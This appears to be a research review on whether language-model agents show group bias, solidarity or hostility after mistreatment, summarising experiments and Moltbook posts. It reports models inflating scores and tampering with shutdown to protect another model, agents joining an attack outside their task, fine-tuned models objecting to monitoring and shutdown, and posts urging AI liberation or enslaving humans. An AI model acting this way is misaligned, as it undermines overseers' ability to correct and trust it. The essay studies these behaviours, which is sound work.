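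The favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. The agents' choices returned to the middle options, as when both recipients came from the same group. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn group bias from human text but also learn a norm of treating people fairly, which overrides it. The conformity experiments fit this explanation reasonably well, because the models there also marked down every outgroup except humans. Neither result suggests that models are generally hostile to people as an outgroup.

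Small biases can add up when agents meet repeatedly. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) put 20 agents in a simulated society for 500 turns. Half were "Kappa" and half were "Tilon". On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could take actions such as complimenting, cooperating, criticizing or gossiping. These actions raised or lowered the agents' trust scores, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents could see these scores.

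When the labels were hidden, agents trusted both groups equally. When the labels were visible, all six models directed more friendly actions towards their own group. After 500 turns, the gap in trust ranged from 0.014 to 0.100 across the models and was still growing. Agents did not become more hostile overall. In five of the six models, they gave their usual friendly response somewhat more often to their own group and neutral responses somewhat more often to the other. Counting the types of action without looking at who received them would therefore have missed the bias. Llama agents, for example, paid compliments about 85% of the time overall, but did so 11.9 percentage points more often towards their own group.

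Lee also tested the older theory that competition over scarce resources worsens relations between groups, by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance at most twice in every ten of its turns. The gap in trust shrank in all six models, from 0.100 to 0.062 in the most biased one. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the limit may partly explain it, because agents had fewer chances to cooperate with their own group or offer it alliances.

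Models may also recognize these experiments, because their training text contains descriptions of them and their results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran Asch's line-judging test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The model never followed the wrong majority when the instructions described a routine group task, but followed it 83.3% of the time when they named Asch's experiment. Two Llama models, from Meta, almost never followed the majority under either set of instructions. In the minimal-group task, gpt-oss-120B often refused to take part. It refused more often in some conditions than in others, so an average of only the answers it gave could be misleading.

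### What happens when giving has a cost

Chen (2026) ran the most thorough of these experiments in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, testing fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main version, eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and kept a log of what it had given and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions in which Chen changed one feature at a time, such as whether the agent could see the log or the group labels.

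In earlier experiments of this kind, the agent could only divide points between others, so it gave up nothing by favouring its own group. Chen compared this task with one in which the agent could keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's candidate minus the points it gave to the other candidate. When agents could not keep points, a label alone, with no shared history, produced a median gap of about 6 points in the twelve OpenAI models that were clearly sensitive to it. When they could, the gap fell to about 2.

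Chen concludes that the effect of a bare label is largely a product of the costless task. Part of the fall is simple arithmetic, however. In a follow-up test, agents that could keep points kept about four and showed a gap of about 2.6. Suppose that an agent in the costless task gives 8.1 points to its own group and 1.9 to the other, a gap of 6.2. If it keeps four points and divides the remaining six in the same proportions, the gap shrinks to:

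6 × (0.81 − 0.19) = 3.7 points

So around two-thirds of the fall from 6.2 to 2.6 could occur even if the agent's preference for its own group stayed the same. The rest of the fall suggests that the preference did weaken. The wording of the costless task also encouraged extreme choices. When Chen deleted only the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of choices that gave all ten points to one candidate fell from over half to a quarter.

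When agents had to give from their own points, the log of earlier rounds affected favouritism more than the group label did. The log added between about 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds and extended to strangers with the same group label. But agents with a log were also much more generous. Most kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a log and at most 2.8 with one. They therefore had more points to divide unequally, which inflates the apparent effect of the log.

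### Copying what the group has done

Chen's scripted histories avoid this problem because they can reverse the direction of the favouritism. Chen replaced the real log with invented ones. In one, each group had favoured itself, in another everyone had split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group had favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group had favoured itself, but the member of the agent's group who now stood to receive points had been stingy towards the agent, while the outsider had been generous. The table shows how much five of the models then favoured their own group, with negative numbers where the outsider received more.

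| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All the models, including those not shown, gave more to the outsider after a history in which their own group had done so. A model reproducing the textbook result of the minimal-group experiments would have favoured its own group whatever the history. Chen concludes that the agents copy the behaviour they have observed in their group and have no fixed loyalty to it.

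GPT-6 Astra looked free of group bias in the live games, where it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, but it strongly favoured its own group after the invented history in which each group had favoured itself. Chen attributes this to Astra opening every live game with an even split, which meant it encountered no other norm there. Claude Opus 5.5 also split its points almost evenly in the live games, but it showed little favouritism even after the polarized history. It copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own.

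Agents may be repaying generosity as well as copying their group. When each group favours itself, the members of an agent's own group are also the ones who have been generous to it. The last column of the table fits this explanation, because the stronger models sided with the generous outsider even though their group's norm was to favour its own members. But many models still favoured their group when the log contained only their own past choices, and so showed no gifts to repay. GPT-5.6 Terra did so by 6.33 points, but Astra by only 0.23, so repayment remains a plausible explanation for Astra's behaviour. Copying and repayment may both be at work, to different degrees in different models.

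Rewriting the task instructions in plain prose reduced the effect of real history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 points to about zero. The effect persisted under every wording in nine stronger models, and Chen makes the full claim only for those nine.

### When their own group mistreats them

Rejection by their own group can stop people from turning to it for support. Chen tested something similar by adding five scripted rounds in which two named members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Agents answered a questionnaire about how strongly they identified with each group. All fifteen OpenAI models went from identifying more with their own group to identifying more with the other, and between 58% and 100% of agents said they would leave. In most models, agents also gave much less to members of their own group who had not led the attack. They kept eight or nine of their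 ten points and did not give more to the other group.

Identification did not recover by itself, but some responses from the group helped. Astra's identification with its own group minus its identification with the other group, on a scale from −6 to +6, was −3.9 after the attack. Fifteen rounds later it was −3.2 if nothing else happened, −2.1 if the attackers apologized, −2.0 if they returned the points and −0.9 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. A reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 models. This supports the idea that agents respond to the group's norms, since a reprimand shows that the group disapproves of the attack. The reprimand did not restore trust in the attackers, and in the stronger models their victims still gave them almost nothing.

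Chen then added a neutral third group and let agents give up three of their ten points to leave their own. In 14 of the 15 models, at least 92% of the mistreated agents did so. Many agents also left when the other group was the attacker, including all those running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Astra. In some models, all the agents had said they would stay, but between 30% and 72% left once the offer was real. Most of those who left joined the neutral group. Social identity theory similarly predicts that people will leave a low-status group if they have somewhere better to go.

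Hostility from the other group did not generally increase favouritism. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. Astra reported much stronger identification with its group, but it treated unfamiliar members exactly as before.

### Offers to change group

In a further experiment, Chen created a rich, a middle and a poor group and gave every agent a free chance to switch groups. Almost no members of the poor group moved, although social identity theory predicts that they would. In eight of the fifteen OpenAI models no agent moved, and in six others at most 10% did. Agents mostly said they stayed because their own group had repaid their support.

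This is a weak test of the theory, although it looks like loyalty. People who move up usually expect to gain something by it, but an agent that moved kept its existing wealth, so joining the rich group would not have made a poor agent rich.

An invitation from the richest other group persuaded more agents in some models. Every GPT-4o mini agent and 93% of GPT-4o agents accepted it, but at most 3% did in six newer or stronger OpenAI models and at most 2% in the Claude models. The models whose agents rarely accepted were the ones that had shown the strongest favouritism after ten rounds with their group.

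Chen also scripted histories in which agents had already changed group, regardless of what they had chosen. When these agents divided points between two strangers, 14 of the 15 models favoured the one with the new group's label, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so by 9.8 points. Yet between 79% and 89% of agents running on Terra and two other models still said on the questionnaire that they preferred their old group.

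## Whether mistreatment changes what language models say about themselves and their group

A language model may favour a group label for reasons other than an attachment caused by mistreatment. If the rejection-identification model applied to language models, ill-treatment by people would lead a model to describe AI systems as a class that people treat unfairly. That belief would then make it identify more strongly with other AI systems and become more hostile to people. A full test would treat some models badly because they are AIs, treat others well, and measure each of these changes. No known study does this. Researchers have tested only one or two links at a time, often with groups other than AIs and humans. They have also not tested whether identification protects a model's well-being, and nobody knows whether language models have well-being.

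### Rejected work, rude managers and unequal pay

Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested whether ill-treatment changes a model's stated political attitudes. They told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarize a technical document according to a set of marking criteria. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently:

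- **The work.** In half the sessions, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave specific feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, saying only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".
- **The pay.** After the task, the model learned either that all four workers had earned the same or that their pay was unequal. The unequal pay depended on performance, depended on a coin flip, or favoured a human-operated system.
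- **The manager.** Half the managers were respectful and half were curt and hierarchical.
- **The stakes.** Half the models heard nothing about consequences. The others heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

These factors make 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards, the models used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy and what AI companies owe their models.

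Models whose work the manager had repeatedly rejected expressed less faith in the system. The shift was about 2–5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points, and was largest for the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". In Sonnet 4.5, which changed most, the effect was 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered medium to large. A small shift can be large in standard deviations because a model's answers vary little between sessions. If Sonnet's answers moved by 0.3 points, their standard deviation was about 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 points. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shift would be 0.2 standard deviations.

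Fortune (2026) described the result as a drift toward Marxist rhetoric, and the models' writing partly supports that description. When Hall and colleagues asked the models for tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished the writing of models whose work had been rejected. Sonnet also became more favourable to unions and redistribution and more critical of inequality, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

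Rude managers and unequal pay made no large difference. The pay result matters for the rejection-identification model because paying a human-operated system more was the closest the experiment came to discrimination against AIs. If a sense of belonging to a mistreated class drove the change in attitudes, unequal pay should have had a clear effect. But the pay condition may have been too weak, since the models learned about pay from a single statement after the task, while the rejections took up much of the session.

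It is also unclear which part of the rejected-work condition caused the effect. The model's work was rejected repeatedly and without explanation, which also made the conversation longer and filled it with complaints about that work. A comparison condition with five rounds of useful feedback would have shown whether the repetition or the unfairness mattered. Some of the models' writing also indicated that they recognized they were in a study.

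The write-up reports no measure of identification with AIs as a group. The nearest result is that Sonnet agreed more strongly that AI companies should treat their models fairly. This is not evidence of identification, because a person can believe that employers owe workers fair treatment without feeling any tie to other workers. The experiment tests whether ill-treatment changes attitudes about the system, but leaves open whether a model comes to see AIs as its group.

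### Notes to future instances

A model normally keeps nothing from a session after it ends, but companies increasingly let agents save notes for later. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues asked models to write a short note about the most important things they had noticed or learned. They told the models that the note was for a future instance, meaning a separate run of the same model, that would work in a different setting.

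The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro told the next worker to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal against arbitrary rules. The researchers then gave the notes to new instances whose managers accepted their work quickly. On average, these instances gave more radical answers if the notes came from workers whose work had been rejected. The researchers call this result preliminary because the experiment was small.

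Like people who read about discrimination against their group, the new instances had learned about mistreatment without being mistreated themselves. But the note was written as advice from an earlier version of the same worker. A model could treat it as its own memory, as news about a fellow AI or just as relevant text, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The experiment does show that a complaint can influence later sessions without any change to the model's parameters. An organization that wanted to prevent this could inspect or delete the notes.

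### Attacks by another group

Chen came closest to testing the full chain. For five scripted rounds, another group excluded the agent's group, blamed it and stole points from it. Chen then measured the agent's identification and behaviour. The identification score was again the agent's rating of its own group minus its rating of the other, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

On this measure, GPT-6 Astra's identification rose by 4.5 points, and it rose more when the attacks were more severe. This result is the most direct parallel to the rejection-identification model in any of these experiments. Astra also changed how it treated group members it already knew, but not how it treated unfamiliar ones.

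But the rise is hard to interpret because the score subtracts one group's rating from the other's. Suppose a model treats both groups equally until one attacks it. It might rate both at 5.5 before the attacks, then rate its own group at 5.5 and the attackers at 1 afterwards. Its score would rise by 4.5 points, although it would be no more attached to its own group than before. Chen similarly interprets Astra's response as a reaction against the attackers rather than attachment to the group as a category.

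When Chen added a neutral third group, every Astra agent under attack from outsiders paid to leave its own group. The result supports that interpretation, because people who identify strongly with a mistreated group often stay and defend it.

Adding a neutral third group also changed what some other models said. With only two groups, leaving meant joining the attackers, and almost no agents said they would leave. With the third group available, 89% to 91% of GPT-4.1 mini agents and 23% to 30% of GPT-4o agents said they would. In five other models, including Astra, still no agents said they would leave, so the loyalty Astra agents stated was a poor guide to what they did.

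Chen's questionnaire did not ask agents whether they regarded the attacks as discrimination against their group, so the experiment omits one link in the rejection-identification model. The groups were also arbitrary teams made up only of AI agents. An agent that turns against a team called Gold for stealing points may respond quite differently when a person insults it for being an AI.

### Telling agents that they feel threatened

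Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, began with perceived threat rather than ill-treatment. They simulated a town of 25 agents with different jobs and personalities, and randomly divided them into two groups with arbitrary labels. The agents, which all ran on the open-weight model Mistral Small, spent three simulated days making plans, moving around the town and talking to one another.

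Throughout the simulation, the researchers inserted statements into each agent's memory and perceptions. These included statements affirming or denying that the agent strongly felt physically or economically threatened by the other group ("realistic threat"), and statements affirming or denying that it felt its values or traditions were under threat ("symbolic threat"). The combination varied between towns, and the researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times.

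They measured attitudes by copying an agent's state at that moment and questioning the copy, so the questions could not influence what the original did next. The five items on identification included "I feel a strong bond with [group name]." They used another four items to measure ingroup bias, asking whether members of the agent's own group were more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind than members of the other group.

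The agents reported substantial identification with their arbitrary groups. Both threats increased ingroup bias, with a coefficient of 0.39 for symbolic threat and 0.28 for realistic threat. The researchers used these bias scores, not the identification scores, to explain how threat led to hostility. The two measures are not interchangeable. Every bias item compares the groups, so an agent that comes to think worse of outsiders will score higher without becoming more attached to its own group.

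The bias scores also followed the inserted statements remarkably closely. An agent's average bias score had a correlation of 0.74 with symbolic threat and 0.53 with realistic threat. Because the researchers varied the two threats independently, the share of the variation that they explain together is:

0.74² + 0.53² = 0.83

Psychological experiments on people almost never explain 83% of the variation in an attitude. The figure is probably this high here because the statements nearly supplied the answers. If a model's instructions keep repeating that Group B threatens its values, they also suggest the answer when someone asks whether Group B is less moral. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that their one-sentence group labels may create only a shallow association with an expected answer, rather than anything like self-categorization.

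The agents' actions followed the statements much less closely. Their average rate of hostile actions correlated at only 0.05 with realistic threat and 0.03 with symbolic threat. An hour-by-hour analysis of the agents did find that both threats increased hostility, with coefficients of 0.33 for realistic threat and 0.16 for symbolic threat. Symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was already present. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups was followed by less hostility.

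Abdurahman and colleagues also tested the link between threat and hostility inside the model. They identified patterns in its internal numerical activity that distinguished threatening from harmless descriptions, and hostile from peaceful responses. They then added these patterns to the activity while the model responded to descriptions of new encounters that mentioned no threat. Adding the hostility pattern raised average hostility from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Adding patterns taken from the threat statements raised hostility by 0.55 standard deviations for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat.

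This is better evidence that the model connects threat with hostility than the questionnaire answers are, because the instructions did not tell it to feel threatened. The researchers note that the patterns may still have carried over other details from the statements. They also did not test whether identification has a similar pattern or whether ill-treatment activates it.

In 160 further simulations, the researchers varied whether the groups lived apart and whether one was four times as large as the other. Majority groups were more hostile, especially when the groups lived apart, but the agents' attitudes did not depend on group size. Nobody told the agents which group was larger, so these results cannot be a response to minority status, which the rejection-identification model is about.

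The results may not apply to the assistants most people use. The researchers chose Mistral because systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to produce hostile behaviour or suppressed it completely in early tests. Training a model to be a helpful assistant can therefore block hostility even when its instructions describe a threat.

### How agents describe people on Moltbook

Laboratory experiments specify the groups in advance, but Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets researchers see whether agents describe humans as a separate group when no experimenter has asked them to. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) analysed an archive of about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents. They searched the posts for sentences that seemed to generalize about humans, then used GPT-5.1 to check whether each one did and whether it was positive, neutral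 or negative. On a sample that people also labelled, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority 90% of the time on whether a sentence was a generalization.

GPT-5.1 identified 10,943 generalizations about humans. In successive ten-day periods, between 40% and 46% were negative. About half of all the generalizations were mainly descriptive, such as "Humans crave attention", and most of these were neutral. The other 5,248 evaluated people's competence, autonomy, morality or friendliness, and they were much more critical:

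| What the sentence evaluated | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 53.4% | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| Autonomy | 8.2% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Morality | 7.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Friendliness | 4.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| All four | 73.1% | 11.1% | 15.8% |

Most of the negative judgements behind the 73% figure concerned competence, so it is less alarming than it sounds. One was "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory", which a psychologist might say without hostility. Such remarks could still weaken respect for human oversight, as Xu and colleagues warn, since many described people as too slow or inattentive to check what agents do.

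Complaints about how people treat AIs were rarer. Most were among the negative judgements about friendliness, which described humans as demanding service while withholding care or recognition. Those judgements made up 4.5% of the 5,248 evaluations, about 240 sentences in an archive of more than a million posts. The search would have missed complaints that used other wording, but with so few found, there is little reason to think perceived mistreatment was a dominant theme.

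A small number of posts went much further. In one "agent liberation" post, an agent wrote that "my kind has been treated as a frictionless resource" and described safety training as a lobotomy. One reply offered solidarity on behalf of the "CAP Union", or Collective of Autonomous Processors, and another urged agents to break their chains. Other posts called for machines to enslave humanity. Xu and colleagues found these posts by searching for hostility to humans and describe them as outliers.

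The liberation post contains nearly everything the rejection-identification model describes: ill-treatment, a class that suffers it, solidarity within that class and hostility toward the people responsible. But this doesn't show that ill-treatment caused the solidarity or hostility, because nobody varied how people treated the agent, and the post could have drawn on the many stories about robot uprisings.

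The agent's human owner may also have shaped its posts. An owner who asks for a rebellious character will get rebellious posts, however well people treat the agent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some posts follow a persona, but they did not measure how much owners influenced them. They did find that a few prolific agents did not dominate the results, since the ten most active wrote only 14.3% of the generalizations. But that figure is calculated by agent rather than by owner, and it does not show which posts came from an owner's instructions.

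Agents did sometimes repeat one another's insults. Xu and colleagues found 36 posts that used terms such as "meatbags" and received comments. In 11 cases, a commenter used a similar term, and in 5 of those, the commenter had not used one before. This could be the start of shared hostility, but the models could equally be matching the vocabulary of the text they were answering.

The study also did not systematically compare how agents describe humans with how they describe other AIs. If agents call other agents slow, forgetful or unreliable just as often, their criticism of people is not group bias. The evidence therefore shows expressed hostility and, in a few posts, perceived group discrimination, but it cannot show whether mistreatment caused either.

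### Responses to insulted and distressed AIs

If language models identified with AIs as a group, they might object when someone mistreated another AI. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied how models respond to other models that can apparently benefit or suffer. Across seven simulated work settings, Claude Opus 4.8 acted in ways consistent with concern for another model 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

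In one setting, a model assigned a coding task to a subagent, another AI working under it, and a reviewer then posted demeaning comments about the subagent's work. Claude comforted the subagent most often, followed by Gemini and Kimi, while Grok almost never did. No model filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10% of its sessions.

In another setting, a model working on its own task saw messages from a peer that was struggling with a mathematical proof. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted or praised the peer in 14% of sessions, compared with 43% when they managed an insulted subagent. A manager's responsibility for a subordinate may explain this difference better than loyalty to AIs as a class, since both recipients were AIs. The difference may also arise because one recipient had been insulted and the other was struggling with a proof.

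The complaints suggest a general standard of conduct. In one, Claude wrote that the reviewer's language was a problem "regardless of whether the author is a human or an automated agent". Cassel and colleagues used only AI recipients, so they could not test whether models would do more for an AI than for a person. They cite an earlier study by Xie and others in which most models sent less money to AI partners than to human ones in a trust game.

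Averaged across the settings, Claude and Gemini showed more concern for models from their own developer, while Grok showed less concern for other Grok models. Claude's bias was close to zero for the insulted subagent and the struggling peer, but it appeared in other settings, such as one where models had to divide resources. The label affected Claude's choices there, as it gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of sessions when the researchers labelled it as Claude Opus 4.8, but to the real Opus 4.8 in only 15% when they labelled it as GPT-5.5.

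Gemini's preference for its own family came mainly from the subagent and peer settings, which makes it the better candidate for solidarity in response to ill-treatment or distress. But the experiments did not mistreat Gemini itself, so they cannot show whether mistreatment would strengthen this preference.

Claude also expressed more concern about larger models. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to build experiments that might harm the models being tested, such as impossible tasks intended to produce signs of distress. They varied the name of the model to be tested, using 66 models of different sizes, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern. When asked to make false promises to a very small model, Claude dismissed the ethical problem. Claude seems to have been judging which systems were more likely to have experiences that matter. If it had sided with all AIs as its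 own group, it should have cared about the small ones too.

In a version of the peer setting, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help another model. It kept working when the other model expressed little or moderate distress, but nearly always helped when the distress was severe. This resembles ordinary human helpfulness, and Claude could act this way without regarding the other model as a fellow member of a mistreated class.

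Helping another AI can bring a model into conflict with people. Cassel and colleagues discuss two examples. In a study by Potter and others, all eight models acted to protect another model from shutdown, for instance by inflating its evaluation scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents joined an attack outside their assigned task. They may have treated the swarm as a larger self, but the cause is unclear. In the shutdown experiments, the models acted against their operators' wishes, but a model can oppose a particular order without being hostile to humans as a group.

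These studies test how language models respond when another AI appears to suffer. To connect them with the rejection-identification model, researchers would need to mistreat the language model that later decides whether to help, and offer it the choice of helping a person or an AI in the same situation.

### Models trained to say they are conscious

Evidence on people suggests that a strong identity can make someone quicker to notice discrimination. Similarly, a language model could change how it describes itself before it complains about its treatment.

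Chua, Betley, Marks and Evans tested a related question in *The consciousness cluster* (2026). They used fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, to make models claim to be conscious. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) write in *When AI Says It Feels* that the fine-tuned models also began to express preferences that the training text did not explicitly mention. The models objected to people monitoring their reasoning, expressed sadness about shutdown, and said they wanted lasting memory and more autonomy and deserved moral consideration.

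The models made these statements without being mistreated. Once a model described itself as a conscious being, it also described ordinary controls, such as monitoring and shutdown, as things to dislike. This is closer to the identity-first account than to the rejection-identification model. It also suggests another explanation for complaints on Moltbook about human control, since an agent instructed to play a conscious being might write them regardless of its experience.

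The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models' objections did not develop into a general refusal to work with people. They remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, and a stated wish to avoid shutdown does not by itself amount to hostility.

Ishikawa and colleagues ran a related experiment on five small models. They wrote 100 questions about subjects such as fear of death, self-preservation and independence, and used 90 of them in training. An unchanged copy of each model scored the answers, and the training rewarded answers that expressed feelings and intentions. They also trained versions with the opposite reward, to separate the effects of human-like expression from those of extra training.

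Two versions of Qwen3-4B were asked whether they felt anxious that their existence would end, a question that was not in the training set. The human-like version said that it did, and called awareness of mortality part of being human. The version with the opposite training said that it had no feelings or sense of self. The two kinds of model performed similarly on most standard tests of ability, although the human-like versions were slightly less truthful.

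This result is less surprising than Chua's, because the training directly rewarded the kind of statement the researchers later found. It does show that training on only 90 questions can change how a small model talks about itself. When asked directly, the human-like models still said they were AIs. They had learned to express feelings about their own existence without any training on how people treat AIs as a class. The preferences in Chua's models also mostly concerned the individual model's own memory, freedom and survival.

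## Identity, role-play or copied norms: how to read the results from language models

Suppose a manager has rejected a language model's work five times, and the model writes that AIs should stand together. It may have learned from human text that mistreated people turn to their group, and be responding the same way. Or it may be continuing a familiar story about exploited workers or rebellious robots. A polite answer is just as ambiguous, because the training that turns a model into an assistant may have removed this tendency to side with its group or only hidden it.

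### Learned solidarity

People often write about groups becoming more united when others attack them. A model that predicts such writing well has to learn the connection between mistreatment and solidarity. If it learns this as a general rule, it could apply the rule to AIs even when no one suggests a role for it to play.

Soffer and colleagues make a similar argument about group labels. They trace human group bias to evolution, since our ancestors survived by cooperating in small groups. Language models have no such past, yet even a meaningless label such as "Blue" changes which answers they accept. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models have learned the behaviour from text without the motive behind it. This could explain why labels affect models less than people, and why reasoning weakens the effect, since a pattern learned from text should be easier to override than an evolved drive.

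Lehr and colleagues tested whether models favour their assigned identity only because they are playing a requested role. They told the models to be neutral and unbiased, which should have stopped any role-play. Gemini's preference in the word-pairing task did not change, and GPT-4o's fell only slightly. In the decisions about job candidates and software, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time without the instruction and 64.9% with it. Models also paired "me" and "myself" with pleasant words when the researchers gave them no identity.

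These results are evidence against simple obedience, but a model could still be playing a character who is biased despite trying to be neutral, as people often are. It may also pair "me" with pleasant words just because people write about themselves that way. And preferring oneself is very different from feeling solidarity with a mistreated class.

### Role-play

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, give a more developed account of role-play. They propose that a base model learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, including real people and fictional robots, and that later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this view, the model is like an author, and users are talking to a character it has created.

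Some of the evidence that language models simulate characters comes from side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. The two behaviours are very different tasks, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The training seems to have changed the kind of character the models simulated. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal pattern that strongly controlled this effect and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

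Marks and colleagues apply the idea to mistreatment. If the Assistant sees itself as deserving moral consideration and believes that people have mistreated it, the model may portray it as resentful towards its developer or humanity. The Assistant might then sabotage its developer, whether or not anything in the system feels resentment. This is a prediction, and they note that in their experience Claude Opus 4.6 has not expressed resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

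The prediction also covers only part of the rejection-identification model, because it explains hostility towards people but not which group the Assistant would identify with. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as if it were human. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about a secret goal, it completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard example from discussions of AI takeover. A character based mainly on humans might respond to rejection by asking people to accept it, while one based on fictional robots might side with other machines.

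Role-play and learned solidarity overlap, because a model can portray a mistreated worker convincingly only if it has learned how such workers behave. They differ mainly in what triggers the behaviour. Role-play requires a situation that suggests a suitable character, and *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* explains the effect of repeatedly rejected work in this way. Learned solidarity should also appear when an ordinary assistant is mistreated in a setting that resembles no familiar story.

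Copying is a simpler explanation than identity or role-play. Chen found that agents repeat the favouritism or fairness they have seen in their group, which requires neither an attachment to the group nor a character to play. Chen argues that the agents also aren't reciting the textbook result, because an agent reciting it would not favour outsiders after watching its own group do so. This argument works against rote recall of that one experiment, but the models' training text also includes a great deal about people following group norms, so the copying could be a pattern learned from that text.

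Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The possibilities range from a neutral simulator with no aims of its own to a model that has alien aims and merely acts the part of the Assistant. If a model had such alien aims, research on people would be a poor guide to how it responds to mistreatment.

### Assistant training

Companies try to shape how their models see their relationship with people. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Claude also uses the constitution in training, to write example conversations and rank possible responses.

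According to the announcement, Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic also says it is uncertain whether Claude is conscious or has moral status, and that it cares about Claude's wellbeing and sense of self. It hopes humans and AIs can explore these questions together.

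The process that the rejection-identification model describes depends on people seeing their treatment as illegitimate. A language model that has learned a reason for human oversight may be less likely to describe monitoring as discrimination, which could weaken this process. But that reason would not justify a manager insulting it for being an AI.

Marks and colleagues see the constitution as an attempt to give the model a new kind of character to draw on, since few stories feature an AI that is comfortable with people switching it off. They cite research by Tice and others, who added descriptions of AI behaviour to a model's early training text. The resulting assistant behaved better when the descriptions showed good behaviour and worse when they showed bad behaviour.

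Another of their experiments suggests that assistant training affects more than the Assistant's own replies. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two requests, one for a probability problem (heads) and one for a plan to poison a city's water (tails). Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% probability.

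Training could therefore explain why several experiments found bias against arbitrary outgroups but little or none against humans. However, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution. Soffer and colleagues also note that assistant training reduces the hostility models express towards outgroups, yet their assistant-trained models still gave less weight to most outgroups' answers. They add that developers' published documents specify which other AIs' instructions a model should follow, but not how much it should trust another AI's answer.

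Training can also make a model's statements less informative. Marks and colleagues warn that if a company trains a model to deny that it has moral status, the model may infer that the Assistant believes it does and is lying. The Assistant could then deny any resentment and still act on it. A calm answer to a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that mistreatment had no effect.

### Where the explanations predict different results

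If a model is only performing loyalty, that loyalty should weaken when it requires a sacrifice, and the effect of a bare label did weaken this way in Chen's experiments. But losing game points doesn't matter to a model outside the game, and a character in a story about solidarity would be expected to make sacrifices. A better test would make helping another AI interfere with the model's assigned task, because assistant training rewards finishing that task. A mistreated model should protect the user's work if this training dominates, but should sometimes give up part of it to help the other AI if learned solidarity is strong.

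An effect that depends on knowing the textbook result should disappear when the model cannot tell what the researchers are testing, but this is hard to arrange. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, audited 576 simulations of social behaviour. When the auditors showed six recent models the instructions and asked what each study was about, the models were right in 65.2% of cases. Older models were right in 50.8% of cases in a pilot review, but that review covered only 39 papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A correct guess when asked also doesn't prove that a model would recognize the study without being asked.

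Human participants can have the same problem. The audit cites a 1959 experiment by the psychologist Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only among people who could state the hypothesis.

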